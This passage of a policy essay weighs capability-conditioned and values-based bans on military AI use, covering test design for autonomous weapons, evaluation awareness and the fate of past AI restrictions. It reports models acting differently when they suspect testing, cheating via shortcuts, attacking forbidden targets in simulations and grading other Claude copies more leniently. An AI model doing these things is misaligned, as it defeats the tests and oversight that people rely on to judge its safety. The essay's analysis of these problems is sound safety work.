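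Luck helps a model that narrowly misses the limit much more than one that misses it badly. In a test that allows no failures and runs at 95 per cent confidence, a weapon exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. A weapon that fails twice as often has only about a 0.25 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one of 20 such weapons passes is about 5 per cent. Nearly identical models that face the same scenarios would also tend to pass or fail together, which reduces the 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 weapons at the limit passes. But if the tester reuses those scenarios, the developer can learn from each failure, and later attempts no longer depend on luck alone.

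### Software that recognises the test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves while a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. During a test it turned the pollution controls fully on, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception and said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

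Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and several 2026 system cards (the safety reports developers publish with new models) include measurements of it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's written reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6 per cent of simulated coding sessions, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Given those rates and its short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model.

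Models can also suspect that they are being tested without writing it down. Anthropic looks for signs of this in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which showed signs of suspicion in about 29 per cent of transcripts. The suspicion appeared only in the internal activity in 6.5 per cent of individual turns, while the model put it into words in about 1 per cent.

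For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used a stricter definition, counting only transcripts in which the model's suspicion that it was being evaluated seemed to shape something it did. The share was 43 per cent, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises the company for saying little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

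A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models in a setting where they could cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work tentative, and these figures come from a single setting.

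Suppose a weapon recognises a share a of its test trials and makes no wrongful attacks in them. If its rate of wrongful attacks is q when it does not suspect a test, the tester will measure a rate of (1 − a)q. If it recognises half the trials, a true rate of 4 wrongful attacks per 10,000 encounters will be measured as 2, the limit in Vehicle V's clause. If being tested cut wrongful attacks as sharply as it cut Fable 5.2's cheating, a true rate of nearly 10 per 10,000 would also be measured as 2. Running more trials would not correct either figure.

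Suspecting a test probably affects a model's restraint more than its perception. A model that mistakes an ambulance for a truck will usually do so whether or not it suspects a test. But it may follow the rules more strictly, or hold fire more readily in a doubtful case, if it suspects one. Test results are therefore least trustworthy for the kind of judgement that Amodei valued in professional troops.

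A test could also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may be careless. The UK's AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra attack forbidden targets in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. Such carelessness would still be very dangerous if a model mistook a real battle for an exercise, and Anthropic now measures how often its models do serious harm after concluding that their surroundings aren't real.

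Developers sometimes discard results because a model seemed to know it was being tested. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model very often remarked that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company therefore did not trust the model's behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency. OpenAI similarly says that tests in which a model reasons about its grading can be treated much like tests it saw in training.

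### Countermeasures and their limits

Keeping the test scenarios secret prevents a developer from training on the answers, but every use of the scenarios exposes them to whoever runs the computers. Companies that served their own models to Chatbot Arena could collect every question people put to those models. A secret test on Claude Gov would stay hidden from Anthropic, which cannot see the prompts, but perhaps not from the Department. Gupta and Reddie propose testing models in a government facility cut off from outside networks, with testers independent of the firms they assess. Developers could then have a model tested without obtaining the questions.

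Secrecy also hides the tester's mistakes. OpenAI could find the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified because anyone could read them, but it still needed at least six engineers to review each one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks that arise when evaluators conceal some or all of their method. A tester could reduce these risks by publishing a sample of old scenarios after each round and writing new ones for the next. This would be expensive, and the model may still recognize a sealed scenario as a test.

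Publishing the criteria beforehand makes it harder to switch measures or raise the threshold after seeing the score. The criteria should also define what makes a result inconclusive, so that both sides must use the same grounds to dismiss a pass as to dismiss a failure. No set of criteria can cover every case, as METR found when it had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's rule-breaking runs. A developer that knows the criteria can also train its model to meet them and neglect everything else.

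Testers paid by neither side have no commission to lose, but they may still depend on the company for access and information. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment. It ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, but relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 on the same terms. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A tester with so little time can catch some false claims but cannot run the tens of thousands of trials that a weapons threshold requires.

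Grading software may also be biased towards certain models. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of bad behaviour, and it was slightly more lenient when told that another copy of Claude had produced them. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, but with a limit of 2 in 10,000, even slight leniency could hide the few failures that matter.

Fixing the number of attempts directly addresses the 64 per cent problem. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, with no right to withdraw one, and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. A strict limit can be unfair, since a good weapon may fail a demanding test through bad luck. The parties could instead allow 20 attempts and make each one harder. If an inadequate model has a 0.25 per cent chance of passing each attempt, its chance of passing at least one is just under 5 per cent. Each attempt then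 needs about 6/p clean trials instead of about 3/p, which for Vehicle V means 30,000 instead of 15,000 in each condition.

The parties would have to count every official attempt, including those a developer abandons halfway, and a new version number should not restart the count. They need not count private rehearsals, because a developer that uses its own scenarios to choose its best model gains no unfair advantage as long as the official scenarios are new to that model.

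Field reports can reveal what laboratory tests miss. Before regulators acted, researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on real roads. But reports of wrongful attacks come only after people have died, and those who would file them may prefer not to. The reporting duty should apply to every attack, with records kept automatically, because a soldier who must decide whether an attack was wrongful has a reason to decide that it wasn't.

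Building tests from records of real work can also make them harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's past coding sessions and had Astra continue each one from partway through. When another model tried to pick out the genuine continuation, it chose Astra's 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. The Department could do the same with recorded drone footage, but a recording can't show how people would have reacted if the weapon had acted differently. OpenAI had a model invent the missing reactions in its own test, and invented reactions might reveal that the situation is a test.

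A tester can check how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by comparing results from the same scenarios with and without a sentence announcing the test. A large gap is a warning that the results may not reflect ordinary use, but a small one may mean only that the model had already guessed it was being tested. When testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also inhibited the internal signals associated with suspecting a test. This requires access to the model's internals, and the altered model is not exactly the one the customer would use.

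### When the test is classified

Keeping the test scenarios secret is the safeguard that works best under classification, since the law then punishes anyone who leaks them. A limit on attempts still works too, if the tester registers each attempt before it starts and someone outside the programme keeps the register. Gupta and Reddie want testers to publish overall results and remove only narrow security details. An enemy would learn little from the model's version, the number of attempts and the verdict, and the public could at least see whether the model passed on the first attempt or the twentieth.

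The parties can't publish classified criteria, but they can prove later that nobody changed them. A standard program can turn any file into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters even a comma. If the parties publish the hash before the test, a cleared inspector can recompute it years later to confirm that the criteria are the original ones, though not that they were any good.

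Independent testers would need clearances, which the government can withdraw. Secrecy also prevents uninvited outsiders from running their own tests. The West Virginia researchers needed only some cars and a road, but outsiders cannot rent Vehicle V.

Public field reports are the most vulnerable to gaming because journalists and humanitarian organisations may be able to count the dead after a strike, but could not tell whether Claude chose the target without the weapon's records. Congressional defence committee staff with security clearances could calculate the failure rate if Congress required the Department to give them the numbers of wrongful attacks and of encounters.

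## How the two kinds of restriction change over time

A ban based on a model's weaknesses gets harder to justify as models improve, even if nobody changes their mind. Better test scores are no reason to drop a ban based on the wrongness of the use, so that ban ends only if someone with the power to lift it decides to. The Department of War might therefore expect to wait out Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons but not its ban on mass domestic surveillance. Most past restrictions have not followed this pattern.

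### How fast progress could erode a ban

Let e be a model's present error rate, T the highest rate the parties will accept, and h the time it takes for errors to halve. After a time t the error rate is e × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>, and it reaches T when

t = h × log<sub>2</sub>(e / T)

To get from 1 error in 100 to 1 in 100,000, a model's error rate has to halve about ten times (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024). That takes five years if errors halve every six months, and two and a half years if they halve every three months. Both rates are assumptions. Nobody knows how fast Claude's targeting errors are falling, because Anthropic had never tested it for that use.

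| Limit, starting from 1 error in 100 | Halvings needed | Wait if errors halve every six months | Wait if they halve every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 5.6 | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |

Making the limit ten times stricter adds only 3.3 halvings, or 20 months at the slower rate, while doubling the halving time doubles the whole wait. If progress is steady, two parties who disagree about whether to allow 2 or 20 wrongful attacks per 10,000 encounters therefore have limits that would be met less than two years apart.

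Progress may not be steady. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable. Some errors also come from outside the model. If mud on the camera alone causes one wrongful attack in 10,000 encounters, the weapon will exceed a limit of 1 in 100,000 even with a perfect model. A ban that was expected to be temporary will then last until the camera is improved.

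A weapon may also meet the limit long before anyone can prove it. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 encounters and the test consists of 3,000 encounters. No failures would show with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon is under the limit, and seven or more would show that it is over. A weapon has an even chance of failing at least seven times if its true failure rate is about 1 in 450, and an even chance of no failures only once that rate has fallen to about 1 in 4,300. If the rate halves every six months, this fall requires 3.3 halvings and takes about 20 months, during which the test will usually be inconclusive.

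Anthropic has faced a similar problem with a danger threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic (2026) can no longer make a strong case that the risk of them helping someone make weapons is low, but those tests are too easy to show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections in May 2025, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of its safety policy.

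How long a values-based restriction lasts depends on how often leaders change their minds or hand over to someone else. If we also assume a 10 per cent chance of this each year, 59 per cent of such restrictions would survive five years, and half would be gone after about six and a half. Progress in AI can raise that chance even if the moral objection still stands, because a company that refuses to build weapons gives up much more once its models are good enough to win wars than when they are useless for weapons.

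### What happened to seven restrictions

The seven restrictions below are well-known cases, not a random sample, and some limit the release of a model rather than a particular use. None of them ended because a model reached a level its developer had stated beforehand.

| Restriction | Bar stated in advance | Judge | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2, 2019 | None | OpenAI, advised by research partners | Little sign of misuse, and a small gain over the previous version |
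| OpenAI bans military use, until 2024 | None | OpenAI | A rewritten policy |
| Google pledges not to build weapons, 2018 to 2025 | None | Google | A new view of international competition |
| Anthropic pledges to pause if safeguards are not ready, 2023 to 2026 | Capability levels, the higher ones loosely defined | Anthropic | Ambiguous measurements, competitors and politics |
| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos, 2026 | Adequate safeguards, with no figure | Anthropic | A general version with safeguards |
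| Developers require human review of legal and medical advice | None | The developers | Narrower or reworded rules, still in force |
| Anthropic limits Claude's own autonomy | Growing trust, with no measure | Anthropic | Nothing yet |

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions and held back the others because it feared misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that releasing the model in stages gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits of each size.

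In August, OpenAI wrote that software for detecting machine-written text would probably have to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to work in practice, while current methods reached the low to mid-90s. By November it had a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, missing about 50 times as many texts as a detector that misses one in 1,000. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone, and released the full model anyway.

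OpenAI broke no promise, because it had never made the release depend on the detector. It gave other reasons, including that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people also gave the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the version already public. The version before that scored 6.07, and the full model's increase over it was more than four times as large. If a developer compares each model only with the last, every release can look harmless, no matter how large the total increase becomes.

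Other people's progress also weakened the restriction, because a company's refusal to release a model prevents little misuse once someone else can supply one. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI.

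Some people doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous enough to justify the attention. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also released a similar model in stages, praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the gradual release as a precedent for handling more serious cases.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had much more explicit thresholds. A model would cross one of them, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming hard and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained that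 threshold.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the two versions for GovAI, a research institute. The new version kept only a higher threshold for automated research, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

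Besides the ambiguous measurements, Anthropic blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Because the policy concerned danger, its measures should have become stricter as models became more capable. But as its models improved, the company also came closer to the point where its own rules would become very burdensome, and it changed them before reaching that point.

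The restriction on Claude Mythos came closer to working as intended. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first version only to selected organisations, so they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had a model as good at finding them. Wider release had to wait for safeguards against the most dangerous uses, though Anthropic did not say what share of those uses the safeguards had to block. In November it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic alone judged that the safeguards were ready, but outsiders can now look for ways around them.

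Restrictions on legal and medical advice can remain even as models improve. In 2023 OpenAI prohibited tailored legal advice without review by a qualified person, and noted that its models were not fine-tuned to give it. By late 2025 it had removed that note and required a licensed professional to be involved in any advice that needs a licence. The original reason was partly about capability, but the remaining rule is about who may practise, so a model cannot satisfy it by outperforming lawyers. Anthropic also requires professional review, but clarified in 2025 that this applies to advice for consumers, not to services between businesses.

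In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it expects to let the model do more on its own as trust in the model's values and behaviour grows. It does not say how anyone would measure that trust, but it urges extreme caution before giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back.

### Convictions lapse too

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words in a general rewrite. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said that some national security work fit its mission, but did not claim that its models had become more reliable. About two years later, it agreed to let the Department use its models for "all lawful purposes".

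Google pledged in 2018 not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. It removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They were describing a change in the world, and nothing about Google's models was relevant to whether the original pledge had been right.

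Both restrictions ended the way a values-based restriction should, because the views of the people in charge changed. But neither lasted especially long. Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, not much longer than a conditional ban with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would last at the slower of the two assumed rates of progress.

Anthropic, by contrast, kept both of its restrictions when the Department threatened it in February 2026, although one rested on values and the other mainly on reliability. There are too few cases to tell which kind lasts longer under pressure, and how much a company is willing to lose may matter more than the reason it gives for a restriction.

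### Bargaining and credibility

A conditional restriction gives the two sides something to work on together. Amodei could grant that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and offer joint research to make them more reliable. He could not make such an offer on surveillance, because research cannot make a wrong use acceptable. A conditional restriction also constrains the customer little at first, because it forbids only what a sensible commander would avoid anyway.

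In return, the developer concedes that the use would be acceptable at some level of reliability, so it will look dishonest if it later objects to the use itself. The dispute narrows to whether the model has reached that level, and the customer can bring its own experts, test results and budget.

Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next danger thresholds could have forced the company to stop or slow its work. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" there to find that models lacked the capabilities in question, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. Near a threshold for lifting a restriction, the pressure would be to find that the model was good enough.

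An unconditional restriction does not depend on how well a model performs. A rule against mass surveillance of Americans, for example, needs no error rate, and a new benchmark score cannot refute it. The customer can only object that the developer has no right to decide. The dispute is then about authority, and a company may lose it to a government regardless of the rule's merits.

The conditional ban did not prevent a conflict between Anthropic and the Department, which demanded an end to both restrictions at once. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, did not dispute the engineering argument in his published replies. Giving a reason the other side could accept helps only if that side wants to agree on the question. The conditional ban may have won Anthropic some sympathy elsewhere. Horowitz, for example, agreed that language models were not ready.

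The other side also has to believe that the developer will keep its word. After Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter defended the old text, saying that it had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause and that whether the company might later change it was a separate matter. The first commenter answered that the condition that mattered was whether the leadership still thought pausing was a good idea.

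A threshold can be clear enough for anyone to check and still not bind the company that wrote it. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's earlier policies contained a clause letting the company lower its safeguards if a competitor pressed ahead without equivalent ones. Many readers had still taken the pledge as firm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders now consider such commitments worthless.

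Karnofsky thinks people should judge each revision on its merits, because a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong safeguards. He would rather have targets that are ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for a world record. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but changed their minds, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

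This defence works better for a company's safety plan than for a bargain with a customer. If Anthropic can revise the threshold for lifting a restriction whenever it learns something new, the Department has little reason to pay for the tests. Humanitarian groups have the opposite worry, that the company could lower the threshold. A contract that neither Anthropic nor the Department could change alone would reassure both the Department and the humanitarian groups more than a policy could.

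A company can make a promise more credible, even without a contract, by accepting financial losses to keep it. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and in February it also risked its work for the US government. This is some evidence that the company will accept losses to keep a restriction, but much weaker evidence that it would lift one on time, because a company willing to lose money for a cause can still be slow to accept that its goal has been met.

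### When the goalposts move

A developer can keep a usage restriction in place by raising the threshold after a system meets it, and a customer can get the restriction lifted sooner by redefining the weapon or accepting weaker evidence. With danger thresholds the effects are reversed, so raising the threshold delays further requirements on the developer. Anthropic delayed such requirements when it replaced AI R&D-4 with a higher threshold.

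Some of these changes are improvements. After publishing version 3.0, Anthropic learned that readers could interpret "doubling the rate of progress" as either faster progress in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. In April it specified that it meant the first. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to better match the danger the company had in mind. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies, which let outsiders compare the wordings.

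The timing of a change to the threshold helps distinguish a correction from an evasion. If the new threshold applies only to untested models, the developer cannot use it to overturn a result it dislikes. An urgent flaw, such as a test that turned out to reward attacks on ambulances, might justify an exception. The parties can also score the same model under the old and new wording. If the model passes one and fails the other, whoever proposed the change has to justify the difference.

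A threshold that depends on a comparison can change without anyone rewriting it. If a weapon must make half as many errors as trained soldiers, better sights for the soldiers raise the standard. But if soldiers leave most identification to software and lose practice, their error rate rises and the standard falls. A weapon that failed in 2027 could then pass in 2030 without having improved. The parties can prevent this by adding a fixed limit, as the specimen clause for Vehicle V does by capping wrongful attacks at 2 per 10,000.

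### Taking a permission back

While a ban is in force, people who want the banned use have to show that the model is good enough. Once the ban ends, the burden of proof usually shifts to people who want it back, who have to show that the model isn't good enough. The evidence may stay ambiguous for many months, and during that time the weapon stays out of service if the ban is still in force but remains in service if the ban has ended.

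People also come to depend on what they are allowed to use. An army that gives target selection to Claude may stop training crews to do it and buy vehicles with no room for a crew. If the army took the task back a year later, it would be weaker than if it had never handed it over. Some releases cannot be reversed at all. After OpenAI published the full GPT-2, it could not have recalled the copies if misuse had followed.

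California reimposed a limit on Waymo's driverless taxis in November 2026. Waymo had opened freeways to passengers in late 2025. In May it paused freeway rides because of problems in construction zones, as Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported. It recalled its software in June and returned to the freeways in July, after an update meant to fix the problem.

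On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on a different freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply.

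Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The regulator acted on one kind of mistake, which had recurred after the company thought it was fixed. Three cars made that mistake on the same day, which shows how copies of one system can fail together. A regulator can therefore have good reason to withdraw one permission even when the system's average record is good.

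Several things made the reversal easier. The regulator already controlled Waymo's permit and only had to add a restriction, as Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes. It could close the freeways to Waymo and leave the streets open, where the company was still providing more than half a million trips a week. Waymo operates the cars itself, so it could stop using freeways everywhere at once. The failures happened in public, and one was on video. Losing freeway access mostly made journeys longer and more expensive, as Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) explains.

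Anthropic would have almost none of these advantages if it let the Department use Claude in weapons and later changed its mind. It cannot see how the Department uses Claude Gov or shut down a model it has delivered, and the president's June memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable such systems without approval. The failures might be secret. Soldiers would have to do without a weapon in the middle of a war, possibly against an enemy that kept its own. An official inside the Department could withdraw the permission much more easily than Anthropic could, but that official would answer to the people who wanted the weapon.

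The Waymo restriction is capability-conditioned. It will end when the company shows the regulator that it has taken "effective corrective actions", with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The regulator is independent of Waymo, and the company can continue collecting evidence on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. But the published condition does not set a required level of performance. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. The regulator has not said whether it wants that much evidence or much less, though the evidence that supported the return in July was not enough to prevent what happened in November.

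An expiry date can make a permission easier to withdraw. Under the specimen clause, permission to use Vehicle V ends after 12 months, so someone with doubts about the weapon can wait for the permission to lapse instead of seeking a new ban. A wrongful attack suspends the permission at once, before anyone has proved that the error rate is too high. Commanders would dislike both rules because a permission could end during a battle. They would probably ask for automatic renewal in wartime, when the weapon would be killing the most people and the army would find it hardest to give up.
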